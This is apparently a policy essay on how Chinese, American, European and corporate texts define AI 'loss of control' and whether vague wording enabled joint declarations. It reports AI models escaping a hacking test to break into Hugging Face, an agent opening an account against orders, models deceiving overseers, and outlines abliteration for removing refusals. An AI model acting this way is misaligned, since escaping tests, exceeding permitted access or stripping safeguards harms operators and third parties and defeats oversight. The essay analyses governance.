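Li suggests that both tests could apply by analogy, with "the AI system" in place of the armed group. Li doesn't work through an example, but the retailer whose purchasing agent opened a second account after being told to stop ordering stock can serve as one. The retailer had overall control because it gave the agent its task, budget and tools. It had no effective control over the opening of the account because it had not ordered the agent to open it. This description seems fair, and more precise than "the retailer lost control".

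The tests work less well in other cases. People use AI agents so that they don't have to give an order for every step. An agent that follows one instruction and takes 500 sensible steps to carry it out would be outside effective control for nearly all of them, although nothing has gone wrong. Overall control, by contrast, is too easy to establish. A developer that trained a system and planned its work might still pass the test on the day the system stops following instructions.

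The deeper problem is that the tests determine who is responsible for something that has already happened, while people who worry about loss of control want to know whether anybody can stop the system now. A government that ordered an attack, for example, is responsible for it even if it can no longer call its fighters back.

Responsibility also works differently when an AI system takes the place of the rebel group. If a state did not control the rebels, a court can still try their commanders, but it cannot try an AI system. If a developer could avoid responsibility by showing that its system acted without orders, it would benefit from having lost control, and the victims might have nobody to sue.

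Li's substitution also keeps the state as the party that has control. That makes sense for military AI, which is Li's field and a main subject of the dialogue. For most commercial systems, one would also have to replace the state with a company.

### What has to be "controllable"?

Chinese officials used *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), the apparent opposite of *shikong*, to describe technology long before they worried about AI systems escaping control. China's National Security Law of 2015 called for core network technology and important information systems to be "secure and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

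The preference for domestic technology has its own term, *zizhu kekong*, roughly "independent and controllable". Yang Jianlei (2026), in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, argues that China must develop AI this way. Yang describes obstacles that include reliance on others for high-end training chips and foreign companies' dominance in the software developers use to build models. China would gain control by no longer depending on suppliers who could cut it off. An AI system that runs on imported chips is therefore not *zizhu kekong*, however obedient it is, and a system that resists shutdown could qualify if it runs on Chinese chips.

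The most common official formula for AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi Jinping used it in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in the same sentence as a wish that AI should run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *Let the Fine Steed of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026), explained what this required. It lists the risks of biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in a single point of view, and misuse of data, but not the risk of systems escaping their operators. The commentary also calls for *risks* to be controllable, which is a different goal from controlling the systems. For example, a regulator can limit the harm from biased hiring software by giving applicants a right of appeal, even if it cannot direct the software.

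Political control is harder to assess. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the Party fears AI "could escape human—and therefore the party's—control". The inference holds, since the Party cannot control a system that no human controls. But a system can also escape the Party's control while a human still controls it. Someone in Chengdu might download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and have it write banned accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The model would be outside the Party's control but entirely under its user's. If "human control" were just a polite term for Party control, this would be a clear case of *shikong*.

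Sheehan and Singer give that suspicion some support. They say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. But the remedies that TC260 proposes for loss of human control are circuit breakers, a one-click way to take control in extreme situations, and a requirement that humans keep the final say. None of these would do much to stop the user in Chengdu. So their remark better explains why the Party would care about a runaway system than what *shikong* means. Any government has the same motive, because it would lose control along with everyone else.

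### Xi's call to "forestall loss of control"

Xi used the word *shikong* near the end of the Shanghai speech. In the Chinese text published by the state news agency Xinhua, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against *shikong*. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), translates these as measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had used the word specifically about AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

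Xi did not say what might get out of control, and the Chinese sentence doesn't name it. The best clue is an earlier passage in which he called for AI to be a trusted tool of humanity and asked countries to prevent abuse and malicious use, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Since he mentioned misuse separately, human control presumably refers to something else, and the system sense is the most natural reading.

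Arcesati also thinks Xi probably meant AI systems behaving in ways they should not, but doubts that China's leaders are worried about misalignment as safety researchers understand it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI, is less cautious and treats the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China wants to cooperate on AI, so it had a reason to prefer that reading.

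*Qiushi* published very different accounts of the danger around the time of the speech. The day before the speech, Wen Ping (2026), in *Let Technology Always Remain a Human Tool*, described a society in which AI distributes information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor challenge its decisions. Wen wrote that people would then no longer be the masters of technology. This is close to the societal sense, although Wen did not call it *shikong*. Arcesati takes the essay as a sign that the Party may be leaning towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

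In a commentary a week after the speech, Zhong clearly used *shikong* in the system sense. It concerns two OpenAI models that escaped a closed test of their hacking skills in July 2026. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because they had inferred that it might hold material from the test. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong's remedies include Xi's call to keep AI under human control, repeated almost word for word. Zhong blamed the incident on the American approach of leaving AI to the market, so this use of *shikong* also served a political purpose.

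### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, contains the clearest official description of the system sense. It does not use the word *shikong*, so anyone tracking Chinese policy by searching for that word would have missed it. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The remark about goals comes close to a definition of misalignment, which Arcesati could not find in Xi's speech.

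According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to have appeared in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The same post reports the caveats that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and that the essay may represent the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The editors republished the passage on the journal's website eleven days later, so its inclusion was evidently deliberate.

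The passage is also a small part of a long essay. It ends a paragraph about cross-border risks, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. The paragraph opens with the claim that such risks keep exceeding what a single country can control. The word for control there, *guankong*, suggests regulation and management, and TC260 used the same word for the control systems that would fail if weapons knowledge spread. Qing was therefore writing about states losing control of these risks as well as about systems escaping their operators.

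Chinese diplomats had raised the system sense before 2026. MIRI's memo quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who in 2023 compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. The idea became more prominent in 2026. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI but has moved up as Chinese models have approached the frontier.

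Official usage has therefore moved towards the system sense, but the older meanings remain in use. Qing's practical proposals show how far usage has changed. Qing proposes research on risk detection and emergency response, and calls for keeping AI under human control. But for international cooperation, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief.

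## How did rival parties come to sign the same words about control?

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams could each define "loss of control" as they liked because neither had to sign the other's definition. Governments that issue a joint declaration have to agree on one text. One group of governments did so at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and another did so with companies in Paris in November 2026. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing instead published separate versions of what they had agreed.

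### "Issues of control" at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Australian Government. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were among them. The declaration does not contain the phrase "loss of control", although the British hosts had used it in the summit's scope document and in a session title.

The closest sentence in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, concerns the most capable general-purpose models. The governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to ...", partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. Later, they encouraged developers to be open about how they limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and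 issues of control".

"Issues of control" is a mild phrase that can describe problems with a system people still control. One reader commented at the time, under a forum post titled *the bletchley declaration on ai safety*, that the governments had stopped short of even alluding to an AI takeover. The reader still graded the wording "maybe B+", which was better than they had expected.

The first passage mentions alignment with human intent, which suggests the system sense. The second does not mention alignment, so one could argue that it also covers stolen weights, but the main parties' publications from that autumn give little support for that reading.

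The US government had the most specific idea of what an issue of control might be. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. It required companies to report to the government on powerful models that could seriously endanger security. The order's definition of such models gave three examples of the danger: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third example uses the system sense and specifies how control would be lost, with a model deceiving the people who oversee it. "Permitting" might also cover a person who uses a model to deceive a regulator, but this is a less natural reading.

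The order dealt separately with who holds a model's weights. It required companies to report how they protected their model weights and, in another section, directed officials to study the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download.

American officials stressed different dangers. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about the harms AI was already causing. She asked whether it isn't "existential" for an elderly man to be removed from his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, an example that doesn't involve AI escaping human control.

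Beijing had published its Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October. The initiative called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a phrase Xi was still using three years later. The phrase appears in a sentence about explainable systems, accurate data and technology that people can review and trace. The sentence does not explain how humans might lose control of AI.

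Much of the Initiative is about access to technology rather than loss of control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes passages in which Beijing called for testing based on levels of risk, a United Nations institution to govern AI, and open-source sharing of AI technology. Beijing also objected to exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. At the summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use it. This fear of being cut off from technology has more to do with *zizhu kekong*, the "independent and controllable" of Chinese industrial policy, than with *shikong*.

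The EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had repeated to the European Parliament a warning from AI scientists about the risk of extinction. The Commission's most detailed list of dangers that autumn came from a code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 countries and the EU agreed on 30 October through the Hiroshima process. Under the code, developers should watch for models that copy themselves or train other models, and for AI's capacity to control physical systems, but the code has no heading for loss of control.

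The Hiroshima list probably explains why Recital 110 of the AI Act lists self-replication separately from problems of control. If EU negotiators took self-replication from Hiroshima and control from Bletchley, they may have listed them separately without ever deciding that self-replication isn't a control problem.

| Government | Text, autumn 2023 | On control | Related concerns under other headings |
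|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Executive Order 14110 | Models that permit the evasion of human control through deception | Security of weights, open-weight models |
| **China** | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | Misuse by terrorists, exclusion from AI technology |
| **EU** | Hiroshima code of conduct, with the G7 | No such heading, but a warning about models that copy themselves | Weapons, cyberattacks, threats to democratic values |
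| **UK** | Summit scope document and discussion paper | Loss of control through misalignment and, in the paper, through people handing over decisions | Open release |

These texts mostly don't suggest that the four governments meant different events by "control". All four would worry about an AI system that deceives its overseers or copies itself against their wishes, and such a system fits the sentence they signed. The sentence mostly leaves out the concerns that set them apart. The British paper describes people gradually handing decisions to a system that works as intended, which is not a problem of alignment with human intent, and neither is a country's inability to buy chips. The sentence seems to cover the concerns the four governments shared, and their other differences are ones of emphasis.

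Wasil and Durgin reached a similar view from a wider set of statements. They found experts in both the United States and China who worried about systems escaping human control. They had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were likely to find some agreement, and they describe their method as subjective. Still, some of the parallels are close. In 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 told providers of generative AI to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, a concern similar to the one in Biden's order.

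Scientists from the two countries also agreed on the stronger phrase. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 statement that warns of "misuse and loss of control". It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, and its signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University as well as Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The Chinese participants evidently accepted the idea, though scientists' signatures don't commit their governments.

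The governments may mean different things by "human intent", because they did not specify which humans. The TC260 rules that warn about deceptive models also tell companies to suspend users who make three requests in a row for illegal or "unhealthy" information. A model that met those requests would be acting in line with its user's intent but against the state's. American companies also train models to refuse some users, so the problem is not only Chinese, but the two governments would want models to refuse very different things. The declaration does not address such cases. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the British government described the mutual understanding reached at the summit as "initial".

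### Eighteen signatures in Paris

On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine chief executives signed a declaration that does contain the phrase. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

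The rivalry in Paris was therefore mainly between companies. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models. Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models, and Hugging Face runs the platform where people download them. A strict rule against releasing weights would not hurt Anthropic but could ruin Hugging Face. OpenAI is in between, since it sells access to its best models but released two open-weight ones in August 2025.

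The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories did not define loss of control, but listing it under autonomy and misalignment rules out some readings. The spread of weapons knowledge counts as misuse here, whereas TC260 had put it under loss of control in 2025. Theft of a model's weights is also excluded unless the model helps, because it otherwise involves neither autonomy nor misalignment.

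The word "or" in the Paris wording lets it cover passive as well as active loss of control. A system's autonomy can grow without any misalignment when its owner gives it more to do, which is how the hypothetical benefits agency lost control.

These two halves roughly match what different signatories had said before. In 2023 OpenAI announced a research programme called Superalignment because, it said, nobody knew how to steer or control a superintelligent AI and stop it "going rogue". Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same year, described the danger of building a system more competent than human experts that pursues goals in conflict with people's interests. Both companies were concerned about misalignment, where the problem starts with the system's aims.

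Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face described the danger differently in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an AI agent. In their account, people give control away, and a developer can avoid the danger by building less autonomous products. The argument does not depend on whether a model's weights are public, which suits a company that distributes open models, though it would be unfair to conclude that they made it for that reason.

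Mistral's position is harder to establish, and what it has signed is better evidence than any general statement about runaway AI. Mistral, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all joined the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and so accepted a duty to assess loss of control as the Code defines it. A company may sign a code to make complying with the law easier, so this doesn't show what Mistral's managers believe. But it does mean that Mistral and Anthropic shared a working definition before they went to Paris.

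Before the Paris declaration, Anthropic and OpenAI had described AI systems taking control, while the Hugging Face researchers had described people handing it over. These are different events with different remedies, so the parties differed in somewhat more than emphasis. The evidence is limited because the statements are one to three years older than the declaration, and a paper by four employees is not official company policy. The statements show what was on record before the signing, not what the chief executives had in mind when they signed.

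The companies' conflicting interests are easier to see in the clauses about what developers must do. Developers commit to install mechanisms that can "shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use". Control here has the custody sense. Anthropic can stop Claude on any servers that Anthropic directs. Mistral can shut down models on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded, and its commitment does not cover those copies because of the words "within their control".

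Suppose a model copies itself to a stranger's server against its developer's instructions. Read literally, this qualification means the commitment does not cover the copy, because the copy is no longer within the developer's control. Yet this is the clearest example of losing control, and the case in which a shutdown would be most useful. The commitment would still have some value, because the developer would have to be able to stop the original. An exemption only for copies that the developer released on purpose would have protected open-weight developers without creating this gap.

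Another clause names *abliteration*, a way of removing a model's refusals. Someone compares the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it complies, finds the pattern that marks refusal, and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer occurs. This requires a copy of the weights, so it mainly affects open-weight models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from removing or bypassing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they do not commit to any particular measure.

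That clause gave Anthropic and OpenAI a statement that stripping safeguards from open models is dangerous, and it gave Hugging Face and Mistral a statement that open models are valuable, including for safety. It also refers to the *circumvention* of safeguards, which happens to closed models too. The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 had followed a jailbreak of a model whose weights had never left the company's servers. The signatories did not call the stripping or circumvention of safeguards a loss of control.

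The parties mentioned control again in their plans for sharing information. They recognised the value of telling one another promptly about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", but did not explain what an AI control incident is. In the same sentence they mentioned the need to "align on incident classification", so they knew they still had to agree on how to classify incidents. They promised only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

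Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Hugging Face, had already been on opposite sides of such an incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could correctly classify it as an AI control incident because its system went beyond the limits of its test, and Hugging Face could correctly classify it as a cyber incident because it had an intruder. The declaration mentions both types, so the event would probably qualify under either label. Whether the declaration covers an agent that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's computers depends entirely on what "AI control" means.

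### "SI incidents" and "AI incidents"

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, an odd time for cooperation on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China win the race, and that China's leadership and media had dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering to help the United States win it.

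The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a way to alert each other to incidents. Each announced this in its own document, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The Associated Press called the one-page Chinese text "light on details" in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. AI was the seventh of the text's eight items.

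Both passages on AI are three sentences long. ChinaTechNews.com quotes them together, and they match almost clause for clause.

| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| **The talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Their status** | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
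| **Their subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Definition of an incident** | None | None |
| **Any mention of control** | None | None |

The two channels seem to cover the same systems despite their different names, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, and under that definition a channel for SI incidents might have nothing to report for years. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name. If Beijing agreed, it did not follow through, since its own English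 text refers only to AI.

The lack of a definition for "incident" is the more serious gap. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which events would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later this had not changed. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

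Bessent's version would narrow the channel considerably, because it is not obvious whose model an open-weight model is. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese company's model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack American hospitals. The company does not run that copy and may know less about the attack than the hospitals do. Beijing and Washington could reasonably disagree about whether the incident involves one of China's models.

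Bessent had said more about what the two sides should worry about. After talks with China's vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September, he told CNBC that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main AI risks. His examples, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, were runaway agents and non-state actors, including in cyberspace. The report's word for "runaway" is *shikong*. Bessent had listed the system sense alongside the proliferation sense without suggesting that they were the same.

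Asked about agents that run out of control, Bessent said that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked. On this view, losing control of an agent doesn't excuse a company's managers, because they still control whether to build and run such agents.

Xi named much the same dangers as Bessent. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese readout of the White House talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and insisted that AI stay under human control. The first point roughly matches Bessent's concern about non-state actors, and the second his concern about runaway agents. Washington and Beijing could not agree in public on what to call the technology, but their officials' descriptions of its dangers were closer to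 each other than those given by OpenAI and the researchers at Hugging Face.

Trump was the exception. According to the Chinese readout, he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should cooperate on it. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Stan also reports that Trump told the United Nations two days earlier that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

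"Control" here means government regulation of companies, whereas Xi was talking about people's control over machines. The two positions are compatible, because a president can oppose regulation and still want people to be able to shut AI down. But anyone comparing the speeches by searching for the word would find one leader demanding control of AI and the other rejecting it. The September texts avoid this problem by not using the word. Of the three cases, they are the weakest evidence for a shared idea of losing control, because neither government signed any of them.

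American officials later moved closer to the Chinese formula. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was also meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries. That purpose would apply even if no AI system misbehaved. If an American power company suffered a cyberattack by a rogue Chinese agent, a prompt call from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an act of war.

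When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, accounts of the result differed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

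Bessent's version differs from the system sense. A targeting system that picks and strikes targets exactly as its commanders programmed it is under their control, but it violates the military understanding if no human takes part in the decision. A system that deceives its operators can satisfy that understanding as long as an officer approves each strike, even on false information. The leaders may have discussed both, with each official passing on the part he cared about, but the published accounts don't show whether they did.

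It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Both governments called it the "next" exchange because the September talks had included a first one. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, told reporters on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade negotiations, according to the *Securities Times*. When a journalist asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported.

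Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did talk about AI there. The two governments met their deadline if a conversation between presidents counts as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. But Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the dialogue, a list of participants or any progress on the incident channel. Xi and Trump were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

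## Did the vague wording make agreement possible?

Governments with different worries about AI have repeatedly accepted the same sentences about control. One explanation is that the sentences were so vague that no government had to concede anything. Diplomats call it *constructive ambiguity* when negotiators deliberately choose wording that each party can read in its own way.

A standard example is Resolution 242, which the United Nations Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, a few months after the Six-Day War. It called for Israel's forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Arab governments took this to mean all of the territories, Israel took it to mean some of them, and the parties have argued about it ever since.

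People who disagree can also settle what to do and leave their reasons unstated, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an *incompletely theorised agreement*. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of endangered species. One person wants to protect them out of a duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can support the same law.

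The difference shows when people have to judge whether somebody has broken the agreement. If a hunter shoots a protected owl, everyone who supported the law can see that the hunter has broken it, whatever their reasons for supporting it. Israel and Egypt could not have agreed on whether a partial withdrawal satisfied Resolution 242, because they disagreed about what the resolution meant.

Suppose the United States and China both required an off switch in every large AI data centre. American officials might want the switch to stop cyberattacks, and Chinese officials might want it to protect the Communist Party's authority, but inspectors from either country could check that it worked. This would be an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties agree on what to do but not on why. If the two governments promised only that AI would stay under human control, they might not agree on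 what to do. One might think that an off switch was enough, and the other that a person must approve every important decision.

Sunstein also uses the term for cases where people agree on a principle but not on what it entails, as when they all think murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. He calls such agreements "incompletely specified". American legislators have often made them by telling a new agency that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", which leaves people who were not part of the agreement to work out what those words mean.

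"AI must remain under human control" is an incompletely theorized agreement, because people can accept it while disagreeing about what it requires. It resembles constructive ambiguity, but nobody needs to be hiding anything. People who all oppose murder, for example, disagree openly about abortion. Sunstein was more interested in agreements about particular cases. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that people who disagree about an abstraction should move to something more specific, which is nearly the opposite of writing a vaguer sentence.

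### From constitutional law to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. (Charlotte Stix later led Apollo Research's search for a definition of loss of control.) They were addressing a split between researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about far more capable systems in the future. Both groups could support the same rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect the next election and the second to keep society able to think clearly when more dangerous systems arrived.

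They recommended such agreements where action is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One precedent they cited was the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The group maintained a strong consensus on concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

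Stix and Maas also described how the approach can fail. An agreement may break down without warning because nobody has worked out which future questions it covers. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Most relevant here, they warned against agreements that stop at a vague principle. A certification scheme with named safety tests gives people something to do, whereas "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not. They called the vague version a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it discourages debate about the principle without producing a policy. Most of what governments have jointly written about control is closer to the vague version.

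### What would show that ambiguity did the work?

Many signatures on a vague text do not show that the vagueness made agreement possible. The evidence is better in the case of Resolution 242. India, Mali and Nigeria had proposed a more precise draft, which said "all the territories", but they did not press it to a vote. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, who helped negotiate the resolution, later said that "the" and "all" were left out deliberately. There is also good reason to think the more precise draft would have lost support.

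Equivalent evidence for the Bletchley Declaration would be an early draft that named deception or self-copying, and a negotiator's recollection of which government had objected. MPs missed a chance to ask Matt Clifford and Emran Mian about this a week after the summit.

Another approach is to compare published texts and see whether governments stopped signing as the wording became more specific. This gives weaker evidence, because summits also differ in their hosts, their guests and the politics at the time.

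| Text | What it contains on control | Did the US sign? | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Issues of control", undefined | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Models that evade oversight, with examples of how | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nothing on losing control of AI | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Human control, undefined, with specific demands about testing and oversight | No | No |

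### Did a sharper text lose China's signature?

Six months after Bletchley, ministers met in Seoul and wrote a more specific statement. It described models that might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying themselves and adapting without permission. This is the system sense of "loss of control". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 27 countries and the European Union signed the statement, but China did not.

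The ambiguity explanation predicts this, but it fits the rest of the list badly. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but China, Brazil and Ireland also signed in Seoul. Ireland is unlikely to have stayed out because it objected to a sentence about deceptive models, especially since its prime minister signed a more demanding text two years later.

The Seoul wording was not foreign to Chinese policy either, since the Chinese standards committee TC260 warned companies about models like those it described in the same year. China may have had other reasons not to sign. The day before the ministers' statement, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a separate declaration without China. China's missing signature is therefore compatible with the ambiguity explanation but does little to support it.

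The Seoul statement was also specific only by comparison. Ministers wrote that criteria for assessing a model's risks "may include" its capabilities, its safeguards and how people might use it, but they set no thresholds. Computer Weekly complained that the statement "lacked specificity".

### Why did the US and UK refuse in Paris?

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. This statement is separate from the declaration that companies and governments signed in Paris in November 2026.

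This statement contained no sharper wording about control. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and wrote about access to AI, sustainability and trust. Some governments still did not sign, which is evidence against the idea that sharper wording about control drives governments away.

Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American refusal. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI. The Trump administration was also hostile to diversity and climate programmes at home, so a text about inclusion and sustainability was unlikely to appeal to it. None of these objections concerns the meaning of control.

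The British government gave a different reason for not signing, which is harder to reconcile with the theory that vague wording made agreement possible. It complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some critics suspected that the government was simply following Washington, but it denied this. If its stated reason was even partly true, the statement's vagueness was part of why Britain did not sign.

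### Specific demands in September 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an appeal that contains a principle and a list of demands. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states the principle that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

The demands are more specific than those in most texts of this kind:

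- Companies should test models before release, as a mandatory step, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

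The official list of 21 September has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The appeal was still open for signature, so another country may have joined by then. Stanciuc named the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed.

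The signatories were specific about testing but not about control. The title could refer to governments controlling companies, while the principle is about people controlling machines. The President of the Republic of Finland's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), describes the aim as keeping the most advanced models under *humanity's* control. This condition is stricter, because a model that only a criminal gang controls would not meet it.

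The demands are therefore a more likely obstacle than the definition. Trump's rejection of any global mechanism to control AI rules out the proposed institution, however anyone defines loss of control. China is harder to explain because, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), Beijing is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, which is roughly what the appeal asked for. Perhaps Beijing preferred to promote its own proposals, or perhaps nobody tried very hard to recruit it.

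### Scientists who accepted a definition

Chinese and Western scientists had already shown that they could agree on a more precise definition. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao defined loss of control as general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, much like the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. This excludes the theft of models that follow instructions and the spread of weapons knowledge.

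They also called for developers to give safety assurances and for governments to agree on red lines that others could verify. Signing such a statement therefore meant supporting these policies as well as accepting the term.

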